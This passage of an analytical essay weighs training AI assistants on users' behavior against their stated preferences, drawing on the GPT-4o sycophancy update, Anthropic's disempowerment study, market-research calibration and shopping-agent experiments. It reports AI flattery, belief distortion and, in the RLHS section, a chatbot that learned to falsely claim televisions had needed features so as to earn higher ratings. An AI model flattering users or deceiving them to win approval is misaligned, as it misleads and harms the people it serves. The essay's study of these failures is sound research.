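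Even though Meta wanted people to use its AI characters more, it found their reactions too misleading to reward directly. This weakens the case for training AI on behavior. But Meta's alternative doesn't show that stated preferences are safer for users, because it asked annotators which response was more engaging. Careful answers to that question can still train a character that people find hard to stop talking to.

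### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used its users' reactions as a reward. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In early May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, and that this had probably made the problem worse.

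User tests before the launch did not reveal the problem. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, and it did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. In this case, the judgment of a few people who had thought about how an assistant should behave was a better guide than the reactions of people who were just using it.

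OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. A thumbs-up is also a rating, even though it is recorded in a log, so the failure is evidence against relying on quick judgments at least as much as it is evidence against relying on behavior.

### Approval before and after regret

If quick approval is the problem, a developer might hope to learn more from how users feel once they have acted on the advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence about this. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, looked for conversations that could "disempower" users in one of three ways. For example, suppose a woman is having trouble with her partner:

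- The assistant might confirm without question that he is manipulating her, and so distort her beliefs.
- It might tell her to put protecting herself ahead of repairing the relationship, and so replace her own value judgment.
- It might write an angry message for her to send, and so lead her to act in a way that doesn't fit her values.

The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as most technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

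To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs-up and looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying that she had sent the message and regretted it. The table compares each group's thumbs-up share with the average for all rated conversations.

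| What the conversation might distort | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users thus tended to approve of risky conversations, unless they seemed to have acted on a value judgment or advice and then regretted it. Those who had come to believe something false mostly remained pleased with the conversation. Some had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and thanked the assistant for opening their eyes.

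The drop in approval is weak evidence of how many people would change their minds if asked a month later. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just told the assistant that she regrets taking its advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who regret a message may also never return to the conversation to say so.

The high approval of risky conversations is harder to explain away, but it doesn't prove that users like being misled. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have valued the assistant's warmth and disliked its certainty. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings probably differ from other users, since they tend to do so when a conversation has gone unusually well or badly. Finally, more than 95 percent of the AI model's risk ratings fell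 within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so many of them could still have been wrong.

Even with these limits, the difference between regretted actions and false beliefs matters for training. A developer who waits before asking for a rating can catch advice that turned out badly in ways the user noticed. Waiting won't help if the user still believes something false that the assistant told her. Her later behavior won't help either, because someone who trusts a false claim will act on it and may return to the assistant. To catch these errors, a developer has to check whether the assistant's claims were true.

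Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model had the same bias as the users. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering responses, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and picked the ones that scored highest on a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as responses picked at random. Unlike the users, the reward model apparently didn't favor disempowering responses, but it didn't penalize them either.

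### Corrections and edits

The most useful parts of a log may be those in which users explain what went wrong. A user who responds to a chart with "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" has identified a specific fault. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to correct it, and asking for missing information. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, almost all of it negative.

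Edits can be even more specific. Liu and colleagues mention a system by Gao and colleagues that learns from the changes users make to an assistant's drafts. A user who rewrites an email before sending it has a stake in the result, and her changes show exactly which words she wanted to replace. A draft she sends unchanged is weaker evidence, because she may have been tired or in a hurry. Some users in the Anthropic study regretted messages they had sent just as the assistant wrote them.

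Corrections make it hard to accept that developers should learn from behavior instead of statements. The user's request for a label on the chart is a stated preference, even though it comes from a log of real use. A developer who followed this rule literally would have to ignore the request and learn only from whether the user kept writing, but the user would also have kept writing if she had liked the chart and wanted another.

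However, learning from corrections is harder than finding them. Praise was a poor guide in these logs, partly because some users praised the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused. Automatic detection was also unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini searched complete conversations, it found only 36 percent of the feedback that the researchers had found by hand.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve two small models. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers for conversations in which users had been dissatisfied. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they also gave it the failed answer and the user's complaint. They trained the small models on each set of answers. On a test of short, simple questions, the models trained on answers written with the complaints did better in three of four comparisons. On a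 test of longer, more complex requests, they did worse in all four.

One explanation they suggest is that the harder test contained clearer instructions. A complaint often reveals something the user wanted but hadn't asked for. A model that learns from many such complaints may get better at guessing what people have left unsaid, but worse at doing exactly what they asked.

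## Correcting statements with data on behavior

Market researchers mostly use statements and behavior together, whereas the argument for building AI from behavior assumes that a developer must choose between them. People who say they "definitely will buy" a product don't always buy it, so researchers look up how often people who gave that answer in the past went on to buy, and base their forecast on that rate. This is called calibration. A developer could apply it to users' ratings of AI responses, given a later outcome worth correcting the ratings toward.

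### Conversion rates

An answer's conversion rate is the percentage of people giving that answer who later buy the product. The reported rate for the top box, "definitely will buy", is 75 percent for BASES, a product-testing service owned by NIQ. According to NIQ's *Success, Elevated*, the company calibrates its models to data on actual behavior.

Suppose a firm tests a new shampoo on 1,000 people. The numbers below are invented, apart from the 75 percent.

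| Answer | People | Conversion rate | Expected buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Probably will buy | 300 | 25% | 75 |
| May or may not buy | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Probably will not buy | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Definitely will not buy | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 185 |

If the firm had counted everyone who gave one of the top two answers as a buyer, it would have expected 400 buyers. The forecast of 185 still assumes that everyone hears of the shampoo and can find it in a shop. If only 40 percent of people hear of it and can find it, the forecast falls to 74.

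Morrison's model estimates random error, later changes of mind and systematic bias separately. A conversion rate combines them into one number, which is easy to use, but when a forecast goes wrong the firm can't tell which of the three has changed. The rate also assigns the same chance of buying to everyone who gives the same answer. Sun and Morwitz point out that such forecasts are useful for predicting total sales but don't identify who is more likely to buy.

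The rates have to come from a calibration sample, a group of people whose answers and purchases are both known to the firm. Without one, the firm can still use people's stated intentions to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share who will buy, as *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) shows.

Bemmaor's model lets intenders and non-intenders change their minds at different rates, so the same share of intenders can lead to a range of purchase rates. In a simplified version, suppose 30 percent of people intend to buy, and anyone who reconsiders has a 30 percent chance of buying. If all the intenders reconsider and nobody else does, 9 percent of people buy. If only the non-intenders reconsider, 51 percent buy (the original 30 percent, plus 30 percent of the other 70).

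Bemmaor found that the actual shares of buyers in several data sets were consistent with the bounds. A range of 9 to 51 percent is too wide for a factory to plan how much shampoo to make. Its width shows that a precise forecast depends far more on past conversion rates than on the survey.

### Predicting choices that nobody has faced

A conversion rate corrects one question about one kind of product. Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*, proposed a more general method:

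1. Ask people hypothetical questions about many choices, including some that nobody has yet faced.
2. For the choices that people have really made, measure how the answers relate to the share who bought.
3. Use that relation to predict the remaining choices from the answers about them.

This works even if the answers are inaccurate, as long as they are wrong in the same way in both sets of choices.

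To test the method, the researchers brought 365 people into a laboratory in mid-afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and had them wait 30 minutes, during which they could eat only what the experiment provided. One group of about 30 decided whether to buy each of 189 snacks at 25 cents and at 75 cents, knowing that one randomly drawn decision would count. Other groups answered hypothetical questions about the same snacks. Some said whether they would buy them, or whether other people of their own sex would. Others gave ratings, such as how tempting a snack was or whether people would disapprove of their buying it.

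The researchers then tried to predict purchases at 25 cents as if they had seen real purchases only at 75 cents. The lower price had actually raised the average share of buyers by 7.50 percentage points, from about 20 to 28 percent. The hypothetical answers, taken at face value, implied a rise nearly twice as large. But at either price, a snack with ten percentage points more hypothetical buyers had just under five points more real ones. Scaling down the hypothetical change by that ratio gave a prediction about 7 percent too small. Adding the question about other people brought the prediction to 7.66 points, about 2 percent too large.

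That last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A version that could draw on all the questions and ratings understated the rise by 15 percent, and the simple versions predicted the average effect of the price much better than they predicted which snacks would respond most. Still, the researchers chose the simple versions by how well they fitted purchases at the observed price, not by how well they predicted purchases at the new price. A conventional economic model, which tried to infer the effect of price from differences in serving size, overstated it nearly threefold.

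In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) extended the method and applied it outside the laboratory. They studied a website where people lend small sums to borrowers and sponsors match contributions to some loans. Matched loans raise money faster, but sponsors tend to pick loans that would have done well anyway. They showed 300 loan profiles, with and without the match, to 833 online workers and asked them how fast each loan would raise money and whether they would lend to it.

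A separate experiment on the site, which matched loans more or less at random, estimated the effect of matching at 1.24 on a roughly logarithmic scale of fundraising speed. Comparing matched with unmatched loans gave 2.55, and adjusting for the borrower's sex, region and line of business made the estimate worse. Estimates based on the workers' answers ranged widely, from 0.90 to 1.63, but the experiment's result was about as uncertain.

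In this case, the behavioral data taken alone was more misleading than the hypothetical answers. It recorded real loans, but it gave an estimate twice as large as it should have been because it couldn't show how the same loan would have done without the match. People could give hypothetical answers about the loan both with and without the match.

### When a correction stops working

A correction learned from one set of choices can fail on another. When Bernheim and colleagues reanalyzed the snack data in 2021, they got good results from purchases at 75 cents alone, with estimates of the price effect between 7.7 and 9.3 points. Estimates from purchases at 25 cents alone ran from 7.3 to 14.7. One reason is that most people found nearly every snack worth 25 cents, so the low-price data contained few unattractive offers, and the method had to extrapolate how people would respond to them.

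A really new product makes this difficulty worse, since the past data may contain nothing like it. People may also be unable to picture owning it. Bernheim and colleagues expect hypothetical answers to be less useful when the option is hard to imagine or would lead people to rearrange other parts of their lives, as switching from a car to public transit might. They also doubt that a survey can reproduce a decision like buying a car, which people make after test drives and conversations with friends. A later version of the 2021 paper relaxes one of the method's stronger assumptions by allowing the bias in people's answers to differ between, say, a high price and a low one.

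Some kinds of answer apply to new cases better than others. The 2013 paper compares two ways of predicting demand for ice cream from demand for potato chips. Knowing that people buy crunchy, salty chips doesn't help predict whether they will buy ice cream, but knowing that they buy what they rate as tasty probably does.

Conditions and populations change too. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a firm that cuts computer prices by 30 percent after its survey. The cut can't affect the answers already given, but it will probably affect how many respondents buy. Fewer than a quarter of the online workers had ever visited the lending site. When the researchers dropped the workers whose guesses ran contrary to the loans' actual results, most of the estimates were between 1.25 and 1.6.

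Asking people about an intention can strengthen its link to their behavior, an effect called self-generated validity. Conversion rates learned only from surveyed people may therefore be too high for everyone else. Bernheim and colleagues avoid this problem by taking hypothetical answers from one group and real choices from another. However, their method predicts what groups will do, and they advise against using it where each case is a different individual. That advice applies to an assistant trying to learn what one user wants.

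For AI training, the most serious failure comes from using the corrected answer as a goal. Suppose the shampoo firm writes 50 descriptions of its product and picks the one that puts the most people in the top box. That description may have won by promising the most, in which case fewer than 75 percent of those people will buy once they see the bottle. The old rate was correct for ordinary descriptions but may not hold for one chosen for its high score. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection among a vast number of responses, so a developer who had found that highly rated answers usually solve the user's problem would need to check that again after training the assistant to get high ratings.

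### What to correct toward

The target so far has been a purchase, which suits a firm that wants to forecast sales but is questionable for an assistant meant to serve its user. When NIQ (2026) announced a new measure that links attitude surveys to verified purchases, it estimated that the gap between what consumers say and what they buy had led to more than 13 billion lost unit sales over five years. Some of the shoppers who didn't buy are presumably glad they kept their money.

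Calibration to behavior can even remove the useful part of a statement. Suppose a woman always says she wants fruit in the afternoon and always buys chips. A system trained to predict her purchases will learn that "fruit" means chips. It will predict her purchases correctly but lose the only sign that she might prefer to buy something else. This method assumes premise 2, that behavior is the better guide, because it measures error against what she buys.

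But the method can also use targets other than behavior. A developer could correct today's ratings to better predict what users will say next month, whether they will regret acting on the AI's advice, or a measured result, such as whether a program the AI repaired runs.

Later endorsement is the closest of these to a considered preference, since it comes from someone who has experienced the result. But it's slow to collect, and many users won't reply. Those who do may defend a choice because they made it, or may still believe something false that the assistant told them.

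Regret is easier to detect, particularly when it leads to an act such as returning a product. But people must find out what went wrong before they can regret it. If an assistant talks someone out of a good purchase, she may never learn what she missed. People can also regret following good advice when bad luck spoils the result.

Measured results don't depend on the user's mood or memory, but someone has to decide which results matter. A diet plan, for example, can lower a man's weight and make him miserable. The choice of measure is nearly obvious for a computer program that has to run, but it would be most of the difficulty in evaluating advice about a marriage.

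### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when ratings come after the consequences. In their main example, a shopping chatbot helps a customer who must choose among three televisions or buy nothing. The customer might need 8K resolution, for example. The chatbot can see each television's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

The researchers scored each decision by a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable television scores the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable model costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

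Training the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation steadily raised satisfaction but lowered utility until it was negative. The chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had the feature the customer needed. The raters, simulated by a larger language model, were in effect predicting how the purchase would turn out, so the chatbot could raise its score by making their predictions more optimistic.

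In the proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the simulated customer rates the chatbot only after making a decision and seeing its outcome, which a language model simulates. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. The chatbot could still adapt to the simulation's mistakes. If the simulation wrongly showed cheap televisions breaking within a year, the chatbot would learn to steer people away from them.

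The researchers then had 200 people use one of two chatbots, rate it, learn whether their purchase met the requirement, and rate the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
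| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row suggests that immediate ratings are hard to correct afterward. People initially rated the two chatbots about equally, at an average of about 3.7, but the average later fell to 2.65 for one and held steady for the other, so no single conversion rate fits both. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did find one for the other chatbot. A correction would need that correlation, and training on the ratings seems to have destroyed it.

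The experiment made hindsight unusually easy. The researchers told participants what they needed, so they couldn't be unsure of it or change their minds, and they saw a clear outcome within minutes. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. The utility score also penalizes customers even when they are happy to pay more for a better picture. The chatbots were small models, already dated by 2025. The result is good evidence that ratings given too early can reward deception, but weaker evidence that simulation could supply hindsight for decisions whose effects take years to appear. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

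### Simulated consumers

If a language model can stand in for a customer rating a chatbot, it might also stand in for people answering purchase-intention surveys. Maier and colleagues tested this on surveys by a personal-care company. They gave GPT-4o a respondent's demographic details and a written description of the product, then asked it directly for a rating from 1 to 5. Its average rating was about 2.95, compared with 4.0 for the real respondents. Across products, though, its average ratings correlated with the respondents' at about 0.72, and a Gemini model's at about 0.54. Maier and colleagues preferred a method that has the model answer in its own words and then converts the answer into a rating based on how similar it is in meaning to standard answers.

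The simulated ratings thus have a familiar fault, in that their level is wrong but their order is partly right. A firm could easily correct the level to match survey answers, but survey answers themselves need correcting before they can predict sales well. Suppose simulated ratings correlate at 0.72 with survey answers, and survey answers correlate at 0.5 with sales. If the simulation is related to sales only through what it shares with the survey, its correlation with sales is 0.36.

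A language model could forecast sales better than a survey does, because its training data includes a great deal about which products succeed and may contain information about the market that no respondent has. It could also do worse, by favoring ideas that sound like past successes. Checking whether the model agrees with a survey can't show which is the case. A fair test would compare both the model's forecasts and ordinary survey forecasts with actual sales, using products launched after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may simply be reproducing results it was trained on.

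Companies already sell such tools. NIQ (2025) introduced a screener that combines generative AI with BASES measures to assess product ideas within minutes, and calls the results reliable and predictive. NIQ is describing its own product, and buyers need to know how far the predictions are from later sales. The method of Bernheim and colleagues suggests a more cautious use. Simulated answers could be one more predictor alongside human answers, with the weight of each estimated from real purchases.

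## Instructions, past choices and assistant design

A developer can check ratings against later outcomes across thousands of users, but an assistant acting for one person has to judge what she wants at that moment. Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent, an AI system that can place orders for her, to cut her spending on takeaway food. She has ordered takeaway every Friday for a year. When she opens the app at seven on Friday evening, the agent has to decide what to offer her.

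Her request and her order history may conflict less than they seem to. She could spend less and still order on Fridays, by choosing cheaper meals or collecting them herself. The orders she placed before making the request are weak evidence against it, since they are presumably why she made it. Orders she places afterward are more informative but still ambiguous. She may have changed her mind, may give in when she is tired, or may never have meant the request to cover Fridays.

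### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people write or from what they choose. In early 2026, they had 267 American adults make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. The person and both copies then chose from 13 new pairs of lotteries.

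The researchers paid each participant a bonus based on one randomly drawn decision, either their own or one an agent had made for them, so money was at stake throughout. Participants didn't know that their later choices would be used as the benchmark, so they had no reason to make those choices match what they had written.

The match rate is the share of new pairs on which the agent and the person picked the same lottery.

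| What the agent received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent got 65 percent right without knowing anything about the person. Compared with that baseline, the prompt added six percentage points and the 13 choices added nine. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices reached 75 percent, so the agent probably missed little that economists would have found in them.

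Two choices worked as well as the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from a set designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Two easy choices did not, because one lottery in an easy question is clearly better, so most people choose it and their answers reveal little about them as individuals. Similarly, the shopping agent might learn more from one evening when the woman hesitated between two restaurants than from a dozen repeat orders.

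The prompts that Claude wrote nearly closed the gap, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Claude wrote them from the 13 choices, so they couldn't contain anything about the person that the choices didn't. The result shows that words can convey what choices convey, and that people had left much of it out of their own prompts. People's prompts were also shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for Claude's. But AI-written prompts aren't always better, since the match rate was only 71 percent when GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and made the predictions.

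An assistant could use this result by drafting a description of the user from her record and asking her to correct it. The woman could then cross out "likes takeaway on Fridays" and write "trying to stop". Ellis and Huang didn't test this, but it would combine evidence from her choices with her own view of them.

The 13 choices worked better for 46 percent of people, the prompt worked better for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for the rest. Ellis and Huang let participants decide which the agent should follow, as a company might let its users do. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56 percent picked it, which is not clearly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

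In about a quarter of cases, the prompt and the person's earlier choices led to different predictions. When given both in these cases, Claude favored the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the two companies' training methods explain the difference, though the models differ in many other ways. Favoring the choices does not mean that a model disobeyed the prompt, because a prompt such as "avoid big risks" leaves many pairs of lotteries undecided, and earlier choices can help to interpret it.

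### What a match rate leaves out

Suppose the woman orders takeaway on nine of the next ten Fridays. An agent that predicts takeaway every week has a match rate of 90 percent, while one that relies on what she said and predicts a home-cooked meal has a match rate of 10 percent. By this measure the first agent serves her far better, although it has done nothing to reduce the spending she asked it to cut.

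The lottery experiment avoids most of this difficulty because people wrote their prompts and made their later choices in one sitting of about half an hour, with nothing to tempt them away from their plans. Ellis and Huang leave for future research the cases in which people want different things in advance and in the moment, or write what sounds good. They note that it may then be unclear what a person truly prefers, and so what an agent should match.

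Even with lotteries, a correct prediction can reproduce a choice that the person would reject on reflection. Some of the questions tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Here is a version with invented prizes:

- Choice 1: $8 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of $11
- Choice 2: a 25 percent chance of $8, or a 20 percent chance of $11

Many people choose a certain $8 over an 80 percent chance of $11, but also choose a 20 percent chance of $11 over a 25 percent chance of $8. The standard theory of rational choice rules out this combination, because the second choice only divides both chances of winning by four. Someone who had this explained to her might decide that she had made a mistake, or that certainty is worth something extra to her.

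The agent with the 13 choices had its greatest advantage among people who often showed such patterns, while the two agents did about equally well among those who never did. Each additional instance lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. So past choices helped most in predicting people whose choices are hardest to defend by the standard theory. The agent served these people well if they were expressing a real liking for certainty that they couldn't put into words, but if they were making mistakes, it learned to repeat them.

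### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their assistants should serve

Neither of these companies says that its goal is to match a user's choices. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

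Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the Friday problem. In it, OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and the pursuit of immediate approval. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this would replace the person's judgment with the model's. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret and help her think, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

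Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists five things Claude should attend to when helping someone. The woman's immediate desire is dinner tonight, and her final goal may be to save money. She also has standards she might never think to mention, such as not eating meat. Claude should respect her right to make decisions about her own life and give weight to her long-term wellbeing.

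Askell and Carlsmith add that users may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", which is very close to the idea of a considered preference. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. They also warn against flattery and moralizing.

On Friday, an agent that followed either company's guidance would probably remind the woman of her request and then place the order if she still wanted it. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email illustrates the complaint, since most people can see why someone might regret sending one. The woman's case is much less obvious, because she might regret either ordering a curry after a long week or going without it.

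Both companies describe these as aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behavior but that this behavior may not always match it.

### Following the request or the record

A company could design the shopping agent in at least six ways.

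| Design | What the agent does on Friday at seven |
|---|---|
| Follow the latest instruction | Suggests a cheap dinner, but orders the usual curry if she asks for it |
| Follow past behavior | Puts the usual curry at the top of the screen |
| Ask when they conflict | Asks whether tonight is an exception |
| Enforce a standing commitment | Refuses an order that would exceed a monthly limit she has set |
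| Help with a plan | Reminds her of the lasagna it ordered for tonight |
| Check back later | Places the order, and asks at the end of the month whether she is happy with what she spent |

Following the latest instruction keeps the woman in charge. She knows what she told the agent and can change it, and the agent doesn't need a theory of her weaknesses. OpenAI has adopted part of this design in its Model Spec. According to KIberblick, preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. An agent that followed this rule couldn't ignore her request just because she had ordered curry for a year.

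But when she types "order the usual" on Friday, that becomes her latest instruction, so the rule that seemed to protect her plan now requires the agent to abandon it. If the agent follows her earlier request instead, it overrules an adult's clear order about her own dinner. Either way, it has to decide how a general request relates to a particular one.

Instructions are also incomplete. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when she asks it to clean up her desktop.

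A record of past choices can supply what people don't think to mention, and learning from it takes no effort on their part. Developers already test shopping agents using such records. *AgenticShop* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, built on the histories of shoppers who had each written at least 100 reviews. It evaluates an agent's suggestions against a checklist for each shopper, covering things like favorite brands, price sensitivity and product appearance.

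A checklist of this kind would describe the woman as someone who likes curry on Fridays and doesn't mind the delivery fee. That may be accurate, but it omits her wish to change. An agent that followed her past orders would also put curry at the top of the screen, making her more likely to order it again.

The agent could take the goal from her request and the details from her record, and look for a meal that costs less and has the flavors she usually orders. This works when her record shows how she would like to carry out her request, but it doesn't help if the only thing she likes about takeaway is that somebody else cooks it.

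### When to ask

If the agent can't tell which of these is true, it can ask her. This is often the most respectful response, because it leaves the decision with the person who knows most about it. But each question takes her time, and someone who wants help with dinner may not want to answer many questions.

As a rough rule, the agent should ask her when *p* × *a* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *a* is the chance that her answer would correct it, *L* is the loss from the mistake and *c* is the burden of interrupting her. The numbers below are invented.

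- On the first Friday after her request, the agent has a 40 percent chance of guessing wrong, her answer would fix half of such errors, and a wrong guess costs her the equivalent of $10. Asking is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × $10, or $2. If the interruption costs her $1, the agent should ask.
- After she has given the same answer four weeks in a row, the chance of a wrong guess is down to 10 percent. Asking is now worth 50 cents, so the agent should stop.
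- An agent that pays her bills notices that a supplier's bank details have changed. The chance of fraud is only 2 percent, but the bill is for $800 and she could detect the fraud nine times out of ten by calling the supplier. Asking is worth $14.40.

KIberblick reports that, under the new Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to state their assumptions or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they consider it a fault for Claude to ask more than necessary during simple tasks.

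The rule depends on *a*, the chance that her answer helps, but her answer will probably depend on when the agent asks. If it asks on Sunday, she will probably tell it to be strict, and if it asks on Friday at seven, she will probably say that tonight is an exception. Her answer settles what the agent should do, but it is one more statement made at a time the agent picked, and it doesn't show which of her answers she would stand by.

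### Helping people find out what they want

Questions also fail when the user doesn't yet have an answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the grooves in the sole. Asking which depth she prefers is useless until she knows that it affects where she can walk safely.

The researchers divide a product's features into three types. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples before they can judge an "experience" feature, such as the cut of a neckline. For a "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation. A feature's type can vary from person to person.

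Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features and could request examples or an explanation, and everyone did so at least once. People then stated a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. These figures may be too high, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference.

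They then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the right one. Each shopper represents a real person from a database of clothes, films or books, and the right item is the last one this person bought or rated highly. The simulated shopper starts aware of only a few of her preferences, and discovers others when the agent asks the right question or shows or explains the right thing.

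None of the five models succeeded more than 56 percent of the time in any category. They were good at searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 percent of the time when it was given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 28 percent of the time when it had to discover them in conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57 percent of the time when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 28 percent when some required examples or explanations.

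The models typically asked between six and ten questions per conversation, but many of these questions did little good. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. No model explained technical features without being asked. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that better information can help more than additional questions.

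Both models that were given the shoppers' past purchases or ratings did worse with that history than without it in all three categories, and the average success rate of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 36 to 24 percent. Shoppers also finished those conversations aware of fewer of their own preferences. Perhaps the models relied on the history and did less to help the shopper think, though the experiment can't confirm this.

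CoShop has an important limit as evidence about what serves people. Its right answer is usually something that a person chose in the past, so it too rewards agents for matching behavior. Saracay and colleagues speak of constructing preferences, but the simulated shopper's preferences are fixed in advance and she only becomes aware of them. A real agent that explains lug depth may also persuade someone to want expensive boots that she doesn't need. The benchmark can't detect this because nothing the agent says can change what the simulated shopper wants.

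*AcCoRD* (2026) also tests agents with simulated shoppers, whose requests can change during the conversation. Some want a product that doesn't exist and have to settle for another. Some will accept a substitute but like it less, and others form a preference only when a particular option comes up. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss this last kind of preference.

Information may help the woman with the Friday habit more than questions would. If delivery fees make up a third of what she spends, she might decide to keep the habit but collect the curry herself. The agent could tell her about the fees when she first makes her request, before she gets hungry.

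### Limits, plans and a later look

The agent could also use that first conversation to offer her a standing commitment, such as a monthly spending limit. If she sets the limit at $80 and her usual curry costs $30, she can order it twice and have $20 left for something cheaper. The limit makes her vague request definite, and an agent that enforces it is following her own rule. She could also require a day's notice to raise the limit, so that she can't raise it on the spot when she is tired.

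A weakness of this design is that she set the limit without knowing what the month would bring. In the third week she may have a friend visiting or be too ill to cook. The people who accept a limit may also not be the ones it would help, as with the grocery deliveries and gym contracts. The agent should not assume that she wants a limit. KIberblick notes that under the new Model Spec a one-off request doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so.

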